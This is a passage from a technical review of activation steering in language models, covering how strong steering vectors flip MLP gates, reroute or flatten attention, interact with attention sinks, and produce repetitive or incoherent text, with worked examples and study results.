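The best evidence that a push can flip many gates, from closed to open or the reverse, without breaking the model comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took activations from two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and recorded how the model's final activation changed. For dissimilar prompts, it typically stayed almost constant except for one jump along the way. In a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, they also compared the last layer's gates at the two ends of the path and found that hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 had changed sign.

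Janiak and colleagues conclude that a stable region contains many smaller regions with different combinations of open and closed gates. But the count compares only the two ends of the path, so it does not show where the gates flipped. If the activations entering the last layer also stay nearly constant and then jump, most of the flips could happen at the jump. Counting flips at every step, and in the layers just after the intervention, would show whether they do.

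The result does show that a large number of flips is normal. Any two ordinary prompts can differ by hundreds of gates in one layer, and the model handles both. Steering should produce similar numbers. If a₀ and s were independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a push would flip a fraction arctan(g)/180° of the gates:

| Relative dose | Share of gates flipped | Number out of 4,864 |
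|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 4% | 215 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 718 |
| 1 | 25% | 1,216 |

These figures are rough because real gate inputs may not be centred on zero. By this estimate, even a dose of 1 flips no more gates than changing the prompt can.

Flips are also an imperfect measure of damage. SiLU passes smoothly through zero, so a gate that moves from −0.1 to 0.1 flips but hardly changes the neuron's output, while a move from 1 to 3 multiplies the output by about four without a flip. It would be better to measure how far each neuron's output moves compared with its usual variation between prompts, and to check whether the neurons that become active together ever do so on ordinary text.

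## What a strong push does to attention

An attention head reads from earlier positions as well as its own, so a push can change both how much weight the head gives each position and what it copies from there.

### Queries, keys and values

Each head multiplies the normalized input x at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Here u denotes the value, because v is the steering vector.

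```
q_i = W_Q x_i        k_j = W_K x_j        u_j = W_V x_j

score:    s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h
weight:   A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ij')      summed over positions up to i
output:   o_i  = Σ A_ij u_j
```

Here d_h is the number of coordinates each head works with, 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights A_ij form the attention pattern. They are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. One more matrix turns that average into the vector the head adds to the residual stream.

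The weights come from a softmax, like the next-token probabilities, so only the gaps between one query's scores matter.

### Pushing the queries

Some steering methods add a vector r, multiplied by a coefficient λ, directly to a head's queries. The score of position j then changes by λ(r·k_j)/√d_h. For any two positions j and j',

```
change in score gap   = λ · r·(k_j − k_j') / √d_h
A_ij / A_ij'  is multiplied by  exp( λ · r·(k_j − k_j') / √d_h )
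```

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) proved the second relation in *DISCO*. The gap between two keys' scores changes in proportion to the dose, so the ratio of their attention weights changes exponentially. If r is perpendicular to the difference between the two keys, the push does not change that ratio.

Suppose a head reads from just two tokens, A and B. Without steering, A's score is 2 higher than B's, and each unit of λ lowers that lead by 1.

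| λ | Score gap | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

With more tokens, the weight ends up on whichever token has the largest r·k_j, even if the head would normally ignore it. Nothing limits the score gap in this kind of steering, because the vector is added after the normalization.

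### Pushing the keys and values

Adding one vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. Adding one vector to every value adds that vector to the head's output, whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one. Torop and colleagues proved both results for a simplified transformer without position encodings. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, adding one vector to every key before the rotation can shift attention toward tokens at certain distances, but still not toward particular content.

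The cancellation also requires every key to move. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, proves that when only some keys move, the shifted tokens' terms in the softmax are multiplied by an exponential factor and the other terms stay the same. In a language model, this would apply when a researcher steers the generated tokens but not the prompt. If the generated tokens hold 20% of a head's attention weight, raising their scores by 1 would increase their share to 40%, and raising them by 3 would increase it to 83%, leaving less for the prompt.

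A push at a few prompt tokens can also damage the text generated after them. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) built a vector that controls whether a model copies an answer from its prompt or recalls one from training, and added it only at chosen prompt tokens, such as those of a planted false answer. A coefficient of −3 was enough to induce copying, and 30 restored recall. At ±100, perplexity rose sharply and the output collapsed. Since the generated tokens were not pushed directly, most of the damage must have reached them through the values that attention heads copied, altered attention patterns, or both.

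### Pushing the whole stream

Ordinary steering adds αv to the residual stream, which moves queries, keys and values together, and the normalization limits how far they can move. If v is perpendicular to the activations and every position receives the same relative dose g, the rotation formula gives each query and key as a mixture of its old value and the one that Norm(v) would produce. Multiplying them out, and leaving position encodings aside, gives the score gap between two tokens:

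```
gap(g) = (gap₀ + g·c) / (1 + g²)
```

Here gap₀ is the gap before steering, and c is the gap that the original keys would have for a query computed from Norm(v). At small doses, the gap changes by about c per unit of dose, as in query steering. At large doses, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

If we push only the query position, the keys it attends to don't change. The denominator is then √(1 + g²), and the gap approaches c instead of zero as g grows. The table compares the two cases for an invented pair of tokens with gap₀ = 2 and c = −4.

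| Relative dose g | Weight on A, every position steered | Weight on A, only the reading position steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Steering only the reading position and steering every position have similar effects up to a dose of about 1. Beyond that, the first fixes the head's attention on B, while the second makes its attention to A and B more and more equal.

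### Two opposite kinds of collapse

"Attention collapse" can mean that a head puts almost all its weight on a few tokens, or that it spreads its weight over all of them regardless of content. The entropy of the attention weights A, −Σ A log A, distinguishes the two. Its exponential can be read as the effective number of tokens the head attends to. This number falls towards 1 when the head fixes on one token and rises towards the length of the text when attention flattens.

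We can estimate how fast flattening could happen using a head that gives 80% of its weight to 10 of 200 tokens. If the weight is even within each group, those 10 tokens score 4.33 higher than the other 190. We assume that every position receives the same dose, that c is zero and that position has no effect.

| Relative dose g | Weight on the 10 tokens | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30 |
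| 0.5 | 63% | 58 |
| 1 | 31% | 140 |
| 2 | 11% | 194 |
| 5 | 6% | 200 |
| No limit | 5% | 200 |

These figures are derived rather than measured. They fall quickly because the score multiplies the query and the key, and each loses part of its original signal. At a dose of 1, each keeps 71% of that signal, so the score gap halves.

At a dose of 1.5, near where the output of Liu's Llama and Qwen models collapsed, the 10 tokens would have 17% of the weight. At 0.31, where the Gemma model's output collapsed, they would still have 73%. Flattening could therefore contribute to the breakdown in the Llama and Qwen models, but it is unlikely to explain the breakdown in Gemma.

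Flattening the attention pattern does damage only while the values still differ across tokens. A head that used to pick out one name or number then returns something closer to an average over the whole text. Position encodings would keep the pattern from becoming completely flat, but the remaining variation would depend on distance, not on what the tokens mean. In the limit where all steered states become alike, the values are alike too, so the head outputs the same vector whatever its attention pattern.

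The first position can be an exception because its activation often has a much larger norm than the others, so a fixed α gives it a much smaller relative dose. If its norm were 50 times as large, a dose of 2 at the other positions would be a dose of 0.04 at the first. Its key would then stay distinct while the other keys converged. Each head would give the first token much more or much less weight than any other token, depending on how its key matched the steered query.

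*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) also derives a flattening of attention, but for a case where two sets of features cancel each other and normalization magnifies the remaining noise. It concludes that attention approaches maximum entropy as the meaningful signal vanishes. This requires the noise to produce nearly equal scores everywhere. If the magnified noise differs from one image patch to the next, it could instead produce large, random score gaps and therefore sharply peaked attention. A strong steering vector flattens attention more reliably because it pushes every position in the same direction.

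None of the studies described here measured attention entropy while increasing the strength of a residual-stream steering vector, so we don't know which kind of collapse is more common.

### Attention moving away from the tokens that matter

The best measurements come from query steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied how it changes attention on tasks unrelated to the steering, such as arithmetic. (This is a different group from the Luo and colleagues who trained the diffusion model of activations.) For each head, the paper defined a focus set, the smallest group of tokens that receives 80% of the attention weight without steering. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, these sets had fewer than 30 tokens, and their typical size stayed at about 15 or below as texts grew from 100 to 360 tokens.

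They then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and measured how much weight the focus sets lost. At a coefficient of 4, the loss was at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, counting each head at each generation step as one case. Large losses became steadily more common as the coefficient rose.

Such losses can grow quickly because attention weights come from a softmax. If steering lowers every focus token's score by the same amount relative to the other tokens, the log-odds of the focus set's total weight fall by that amount. A set that starts with 80% of the weight drops to 60% when its relative scores fall by 1, 35% when they fall by 2, and 7% when they fall by 4.

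The consequences appear in arithmetic problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the model must find the total with a tip. The steered model replied, in fluent English, that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 such problems, steering with a coefficient of 5 lowered the model's accuracy from 75% to 53%. The steered model wrongly reported missing information in 11% of its answers, compared with none before steering.

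#### The repair

One way to prevent rerouting is to make the steering vector perpendicular to the main differences between keys. Luo and colleagues found that this preserved performance on the other tasks but eliminated most of the steering effect, even when they removed from the vector only the directions accounting for 20% of the variance in the keys. This is unsurprising, since a push on the queries can act only by changing attention weights.

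Their method, SKOP, is more selective. It collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of other tokens on 4,000 ordinary examples. It then finds the few directions that account for 90% of the total squared size of these differences, and removes those directions from the steering vector. Steering can still move attention weight among the focus tokens, but it moves less weight from them to other tokens. SKOP changes the vector only in the 20% of heads where rerouting is likely to be worst.

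| Measure, Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, scored 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Instruction following | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Commonsense completion | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic problems | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

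They report that performance on the other tasks fell 5 to 7 times less, while over 95% of the steering effect was kept. The focus sets also lost less weight, with losses of at least 10 points in 10% of cases, down from 31%.

SKOP weakens the push as well as changing its direction, but the original direction caused most of the harm. To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after SKOP, without changing their direction. Steering worked about as well as with SKOP, but average accuracy on commonsense completion and arithmetic was 36%, compared with 63% with SKOP.

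In a further experiment, the researchers steered only the high-risk heads, at a coefficient of 4, and separated the part of the vector that SKOP keeps from the part it removes.

| Vector added to the high-risk heads | Truthful and informative answers | Accuracy on other tasks | Cases where the focus set lost at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 72.9% | |
| Full vector | 54.5% | 43.8% | 48% |
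| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5% | 66.9% | 12% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8% | 54.5% | 33% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3% | 28.2% | 57% |

In every row, accuracy falls as the focus set loses more attention weight. Two pushes of equal length in the same heads left accuracy at 67% and 28%. These results are strong evidence that query steering damages other abilities mainly by moving attention weight out of the focus set.

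SKOP also helped with longer texts. The model had to retrieve a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens while following a steered instruction to put the answer in quotation marks. Retrieval accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP. At 1,000 tokens, all three were above 99%. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens that can draw attention weight away from the relevant ones, so the same change in score gaps can do more harm.

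#### What changes for residual-stream steering

SKOP does not carry over directly to residual-stream steering, which also moves the keys, the values and the inputs to the MLPs. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. For comparison, they tested ordinary difference-of-means steering of the residual stream, which did more damage than query steering, with accuracy of 25% on the science questions and 14% on the arithmetic problems. However, they chose the strength for the best steering effect, not to match the dose used in query steering. Some of the damage may come from rerouting, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

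Residual-stream vectors also differ in how much they shift attention. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) measured the share of attention that audio language models give to the recording instead of the text. A vector built from instructions to focus on the audio changed this share significantly, mostly in later layers, while a vector built from the audio left it largely unchanged.

### Attention sinks

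Many attention heads give much of their weight to one position, often the first, that carries little relevant content. Such a position is called an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two functions a sink can have, both of which produce the same attention pattern. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero and add almost nothing to the residual stream. The sink can also have a value vector of ordinary size, which the head copies to many positions.

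One study tested attention sinks with near-zero values in image-processing networks. Setting a sink's value to exactly zero made little difference. Preventing the head from attending to the sink was disruptive, because the head's attention weight then went to tokens with ordinary values. If language models behave similarly, a steering push that draws weight away from a sink could make heads that normally add almost nothing to the residual stream start writing to it.

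Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, measured how much weight a sink loses as a push grows. The experiment used Ultravox, a model that takes audio and is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and recordings of six people speaking in turn. Das wanted the model to describe a chosen speaker. In 100 of the model's 1,024 heads, he added a number B to the attention scores for that speaker's part of the recording and subtracted B from the scores for the other five. Because this shifts scores directly, it resembles query steering more than residual-stream steering.

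At B = 2, 82% of the weight that the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers, as intended. At B = 5, only 17% came from them, while 42% came from the prompt text and 41% from the sink. At B = 10,000, the sink supplied 56%. The softmax takes weight from the other speakers first because the score gap between them and the chosen speaker changes by 2B, while the gap with the sink and the prompt changes by only B.

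Das also repeated the focus-set measurement. At B = 5, the focus set lost at least a tenth of its weight in 76% of cases, yet the model described the chosen speaker in 98.7% of trials. It still did so in 99.0% of trials at B = 10,000, where the 100 heads attended almost entirely to the chosen speaker. Attention in a tenth of the heads can therefore collapse almost completely onto a few tokens without breaking the output. But the choice of heads matters, because with a different set of 100, an automatic judge could not match the description to any speaker in 70% of trials, compared with 40% with no intervention.

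Attention sinks can also make a head respond less to steering, because a head that attends almost entirely to an unsteered position has little of the steering vector to copy. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) examined which heads respond to a vector that makes a model perform a task. Randomly chosen heads mostly attended to the first token and barely responded. The heads that used the vector attended less to the first token and more to the final positions.

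### Steering through the values

Refusal steering, which makes a model more or less willing to decline a request, seems to act mostly through what attention heads copy. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. At every generation step, they also ran the model without steering and used its attention weights in the steered run. This reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average. Doing the same with the value vectors reduced it by 64%.

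Since every steered position carries the same vector, each head copies a fixed vector into the stream:

```
contribution of v through one head = W_O W_V (v ⊙ γ) × a positive factor
```

Here γ is the list of normalization weights and W_O is the head's output matrix. The factor depends on the lengths of the activations, but the direction is the same for every prompt. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector. In one Gemma head it pointed towards words such as "forbidden", even for a steering vector that could not itself be interpreted by the words it pointed towards. Removing only this direct contribution reduced the effect by 47%. The rest of the 64% came from indirect changes, in which earlier layers respond to the push and alter the values that later heads copy.

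*Small Vectors, Big Effects* similarly concludes that one of its reasoning vectors did not need to pass through attention, because adding the vector after the attention step worked as well as adding it before.

Other kinds of steering do depend on the attention pattern. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times, and used steering to control what each pass does. On a task that required following a chain of eight links, a model called Ouro solved 251 of 256 problems with steering and none without it. Copying only the steered attention patterns into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. Attention patterns probably matter more here because following a chain requires reading the right item at each step, whereas a refusal can start from the same few words whatever the request says.

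These experiments used strengths at which steering works, so they don't show which route causes the breakdown. Torop and colleagues provide more direct evidence by finding the largest coefficient at which a judge rated no more than 3% of responses as ungrammatical or incoherent. They measured this limit for steering the queries alone, the values alone, and the normalized input to attention, which changes both. The limit for queries was 3 to 8 times larger than the limit for values, while the limit for the input was about the same as for values.

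The coefficients can be compared fairly here, though this is usually hard for different vectors. In the researchers' simplified transformer, pushing the attention input with a given coefficient is exactly the same as pushing both the queries and the values with that coefficient, because the push on the keys cancels. When the combined push starts to produce incoherent text, the query push alone would still be well below the coefficient at which it causes incoherence, so the values seem to set the limit. This held for both models and every behaviour tested, although for the truthfulness dataset, one of four, the researchers used the best-performing coefficient instead of measuring incoherence.

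Query steering can still leave a model fluent but unable to use its prompt, as in the pizza problem. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods that add vectors to activations lost fluency as steering grew stronger. Methods that only reweight attention stayed fluent, but one of them similarly produced text that was less and less relevant to the request.

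The study suggests that reweighting is gentler because it constrains what the model can compute, while adding vectors can push activations out of distribution. The mathematics of a single head supports this. Changing only the weights still gives an average of values computed from the text, whereas pushing the values adds a vector that may lie far outside their range. But reweighting doesn't guarantee ordinary activations, because an average of ordinary values can still be unusual and later layers receive the altered outputs of many heads at once.

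The method of Cheng and colleagues could test whether rerouted attention explains why strong residual-stream steering breaks a model. The test would hold attention weights at their unsteered values while applying a steering strength that normally makes the text incoherent. If the text were still incoherent, rerouting could not be the cause. If it became coherent again, rerouting would be a necessary part of the breakdown.

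## How distorted activations become repetitive or incoherent text

Each token a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small distortion in one prediction can grow over the course of a text, even though the steering vector stays the same.

### From one token to a loop

A feedback loop could turn steering into repetition as follows:

1. Steering raises the probability of a few words, many of them related to the target concept.
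2. The sampling program picks one of these words, which joins the context.
3. At the next position, the same vector is in the residual stream again and gives the same few words the same advantage.
4. Attention heads and neurons that copy repeated text raise the probability of words already in the context.
5. The model produces one of these words again, which strengthens the copying.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed the first step at very large α, where a few tokens dominate the predictions. At working strengths, steering may not need to make a word likely by itself. In an invented example, a word starts with log-odds of −5 against all other words, each recent occurrence adds 1, and steering adds a fixed amount.

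| Added by steering | No recent occurrence | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Without steering, the word has to occur five times before it is as likely as all the others together, which would rarely happen by chance. A push of 4 reduces the number of occurrences needed to one.

The example assumes that the effects of steering and context on the log-odds add together, as Bigelow and colleagues found for yes-or-no answers. But their prompts contained earlier answers, not repeated words, and each additional answer had less effect than the one before.

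Adding the vector again at every step may not cause most of the damage. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports the same maximum steering factor for steering all generated tokens as for steering only the last prompt token. If repeated addition caused most of the damage, the maximum should be lower for all generated tokens. However, the reported limits are round numbers, so a coarse search could have hidden a difference.

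### How models copy repeated text

The best-known copying component is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "garden gate" and later "garden" again, the induction head can predict "gate". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "gate" also holds information about "garden". At the second "garden", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "gate" and raises its probability as the next token. If a text reads "joy joy joy", the token after each earlier "joy" is another "joy", so the head predicts one more.

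*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the other components involved in repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found repetition neurons throughout the network. Those in intermediate layers detect repeated patterns, and those in higher layers amplify the copying. Doan and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons often act on signals from induction heads. Yao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that represent repetition. A steering vector with a component along one of these directions might directly make a model repeat itself, whatever concept the vector is for.

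The survey also covers the 2022 work that introduced Pseudo-Repetition Penalization, a training method for reducing loops. That work showed that once a model starts repeating content, the probability of repeating it again rises rapidly. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) interpret repetition as a fallback for a model that can't identify a plausible continuation.

Under the fallback account, steering could also cause loops without favouring any particular word. A strong push weakens the prompt's signal, which could leave the model uncertain and make it copy earlier text. Just before such a loop starts, the next-word probabilities should be spread out, whereas they should already be concentrated on a few words if steering favours those words. The copied text may also be unrelated to the target concept.

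*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in unsteered models that generated up to 2,500 tokens. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who fitted curves for preference and utility.) During a loop, some attention heads put most of their weight on a short stretch of recent text. Output diversity stayed high at first, then dropped abruptly and did not recover. Smaller models collapsed earlier and more often.

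They also explain why a loop is stable once it exists. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, an attention score depends on the query, the key and the distance between them. Suppose the text repeats every P tokens and the queries and keys do too. Then

```
q_t ≈ q_(t−P)   and   k_i ≈ k_(i−P)     imply     s(t, i) ≈ s(t−P, i−P)
```

because the distance t − i is the same on both sides. Each head then does almost exactly what it did one cycle earlier, so the model is likely to produce the same token as before. The argument carries over to steering at every generated token, since a constant vector adds the same amount in each cycle. It does not explain how the loop starts.

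Xu and colleagues attribute part of the loop's stability to the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. But a complete cache gives the same results as recomputing those keys and values, so it can't cause a loop by itself. It can make a loop worse when memory is limited and the program keeps only the tokens that receive the most attention, because in a loop those are the repeated tokens.

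The strongest evidence that repeated text sustains these loops comes from an experiment in which a program deleted the repeated stretch from the cache, along with some other context, when a monitor detected a loop. This cut the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points.

These experiments on copying all used unsteered models. None of the studies described here disabled induction heads or repetition neurons in a steered model, or deleted the repeated text from its cache. If a steered model immediately produced the same words again after such a deletion, the steering vector would be enough to cause the repetition without copying.

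### Kinds of failure

Steered text can also fail without repeating itself. The examples in the table come from *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, and *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026).

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Word loop | "contentment contentment" | The same word many times in a row |
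| Phrase recycling | "I ponder on the nature of" in sentence after sentence | Few different words, repeated five-word sequences |
| Scrambled text | "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" | High perplexity, invented words |
| Mixed languages | "La statement you provided" | Words from a second language |
| Empty output | A few characters or none | Length |
| Endless output | A loop that runs to the token limit | Length together with low diversity |

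Steering can cause both empty and endless outputs by changing the logit of the end token, the special token a model produces to finish its answer. Raising this logit enough ends the answer at once, while lowering it keeps the answer going. A loop also keeps the answer going, because the end token has about the same chance in every cycle. When the program samples tokens, a 0.1% chance per token makes the loop last 1,000 tokens on average, but if the program always picks the most likely token, the loop never ends.

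Xu and colleagues count a run as a loop only if it uses at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed, contains few distinct tokens and shrinks a lot under ordinary file compression. The last two conditions are needed because some good answers are also long.

### An audit of two detectors

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared two ways of finding broken text. The first is a detector that flags any output with fewer than 20 characters, a word repeated at least six times in a row, or a character repeated at least 21 times in a row. The second is the diversity ratio, which is based on the number of different words in each output divided by its total number of words. The ratio is the average of this fraction over the steered outputs divided by the average without steering, so a ratio of 1 means the average is the same as without steering.

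One experiment steered a small Qwen model along the sum of three sparse-autoencoder features related to philosophical and introspective language. Surprise is the average −log p over the tokens of the steered output, where p is the probability the unsteered model assigns to each token.

| Coefficient | Outputs flagged | Diversity ratio | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,500 | 51.4% | | 3.29 |
| −1,000 | 30.6% | 0.95 | 1.04 |
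| −500 | 4.2% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.32 |
| +500 | 0% | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| +1,000 | 100% | | 1.33 |

At −1,000, the rules flag 30.6% of the outputs while diversity is almost normal. At +500, diversity is about a third of normal and the rules flag nothing. (The 0.35 covers only the practical prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe.)

The result at +500 arose because the model was recycling phrases, and a phrase can recur many times without any single word occurring six times in a row. The result at −1,000 is less obvious, because word loops should lower diversity. But the diversity ratio is an average over outputs that may be broken in different ways, so it can still be near 1 if the loops were short, if the flagged outputs were only a few characters long, or if the other outputs had unusually many different words, as scrambled text often does.

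Steering with another feature produced a word loop that passed all three rules because commas separated the words (", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings"). Distinct words made up only 9% of the text, compared with 62% without steering. Surprise was 0.41, only slightly above the normal 0.33.

### Why low perplexity can hide a collapse

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it improves (falls) the longer a model repeats itself, because the easily predicted tokens of a long loop outweigh the ones that started it. Suppose a loop takes ten tokens to form, each with a −log p of 6, and every later token has a −log p of 0.1. After 20 tokens, the text has a perplexity of 21, about the same as ordinary text with an average −log p of 3. After 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2.0.

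Jeong found this pattern when steering nine small models towards emotions such as calm and desperation. At each layer, Jeong added a vector whose length was a set fraction of the residual stream's, from 0.005 to 0.05. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the effect appeared as this fraction rose from 0.01 to 0.02. A separate classifier's probability that an angry text expressed anger fell from 0.95 to 0.04, and its probability of joy rose from almost zero to 0.53.

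The table compares perplexity at the weakest and strongest settings, for six of the nine models.

| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruct | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetitive |
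| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 | Incoherent |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 | Incoherent |

Under stronger steering, the instruct version of Gemma-3 repeated words, while GPT-2 still wrote coherent text. Perplexity nevertheless got worse for GPT-2 and improved for Gemma-3, because the repeated words were easy for a separate language model to predict.

The ratio can't separate coherent from repetitive text, although Jeong presents it as a way to define these regimes. The base version of Gemma-2 has the lowest ratio in the table, below both Gemma-3 models, yet Jeong classes it as coherent. Either someone has to read the outputs to tell coherent text from repetitive text, or the Gemma-2 text was repetitive too.

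The comparison between models is also uneven because steering adds the vector at every layer, 12 times in GPT-2 and 28 times in the Llama and Qwen models. Depth can't fully explain the differences, since the Gemma models have 26 layers and failed differently. The program always picked the most likely token, so the incoherent text didn't come from unlucky sampling. In the Llama and Qwen models, steering must have changed which token ranked first.

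The audit of the Qwen model shows the same problem with surprise. At +1,000, every output was flagged, but surprise was lower than at +500, where no output was. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* concludes that recycled phrases score better on surprise than a real change of style does. This is often true, but recycled text can also be surprising if the phrases themselves are unusual. At one setting, surprise was 6.8 times the normal level and most outputs were still recycled, with only 12 of 96 having normal diversity and no repeated five-word sequence.

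### Direction and the type of failure

Pushes that move an activation about equally far can make the text fail in different ways. The steering-grid study compared three kinds of push that made activations 50 to 58% longer and left them at a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals. It counted flagged outputs and outputs with placeholder text, in which the model kept the format of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with invented codes such as "(CCL)".

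| Push | Outputs with placeholder text | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| One of the features | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |

The sum of features produced placeholder text about 40 times as often as random directions did, but outputs from the random directions were flagged about twice as often. Five other sums of three features, with almost the same length, produced no placeholder text in 360 outputs, though between 8% and 54% of each sum's outputs were flagged. The placeholder result rests on only seven outputs, but it is clearly specific to the direction.

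In a Gemma model, the direction of the push also strongly affected word loops. On practical prompts, 58.3% of outputs were flagged when the push was a sum of three features, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same length. These results are hard to explain if text breaks down only because activations are far from their usual range.

### Layers and languages

The layer also matters. Srivastav steered two small models between English, Chinese and Spanish and measured how often the output repeated itself at each layer and steering strength. The steering coefficients went up to 30, where a coefficient of 1 moved the activation by the average distance between the source and target languages along the steering direction.

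In both models, repetition was worst at the last layer, layer 24 in a Qwen model and layer 16 in a Llama model. Almost all the Qwen model's output was in Chinese characters at every nonzero coefficient there, so the language score alone would have shown success while the text looped. But the last layer also worked well with a small enough push:

| Setting, English to Chinese | Share of Chinese characters | Repetition rate |
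|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, coefficient 0.5 | 98.1% | 0.036 |
| Layer 17, coefficient 3 | 94.9% | 0.043 |

The loops may occur because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last layer. Steering there favours nearly the same tokens at every step, and no later attention or MLP layer can adjust the effect to the context. Another possible reason is that the same coefficient is a larger relative dose at the last layer, as in Raimondi and Gabbrielli's comparison of layers. Srivastav reports that the best range in the Qwen model, layers 17 to 23 at moderate coefficients, corresponds to relative doses of about 0.1 to 0.4.

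Mixed-language text can be a sign of too little steering. When Srivastav steered the Llama model from Spanish to English at layer 9, a coefficient of 1 gave a Spanish reply containing English words such as "clarify", while a coefficient of 2 gave fluent English.

Strong steering can also make a model mix languages, even when the vector has nothing to do with language. In Jeong's tests on Qwen2.5 models, emotion vectors at a strength of 0.03 or more put Chinese words into English text. The words were related to the emotion. Steering towards desperation produced the Chinese word for "searched", and steering towards hostility produced the one for "invade". A multilingual vocabulary has words for the same idea in several languages, so a push towards the idea could make all of them more likely. The push also weakens the rest of the signal, including the information that the text is in English,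 so a Chinese word could become the most likely. This explanation is an inference, and Jeong saw the effect only in Qwen models.

### Chaos and repetition in a continuous loop

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified feedback loop in which steering can be analysed mathematically. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x. Instead of picking a token, the program averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of x:

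```
x_next = Σ p(z)·e(z)      with  p = softmax(y(x)/T)
```

Here e(z) is the embedding of token z, y(x) are the steered model's logits, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The steering vector is added at every position, including those in the prompt.

For each combination of steering strength and temperature, Jones recorded whether the loop settled into a repeating cycle or became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. In models whose input and output embeddings are the same, the derivative of one step is

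```
(1/T) · Cov(e) · J
```

Cov(e) is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities. J is the derivative of the network's final normalized activation with respect to x. If one token has nearly all the probability, the covariance is close to zero, so small differences shrink and the loop tends to repeat. If several tokens compete, small differences can grow. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, next-token entropy was 1.62 nats higher in chaotic settings than in repeating ones at the same temperature. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.)

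Very small changes in steering strength switched the loop between chaos and different repeating texts, such as "is it is it" and paragraphs that all read "The existence". A point where a small change in a setting alters long-term behaviour like this is called a bifurcation. At one setting, with the same vector and temperature, the loop produced either of these texts, depending on its starting vector.

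#### Steering along one neuron

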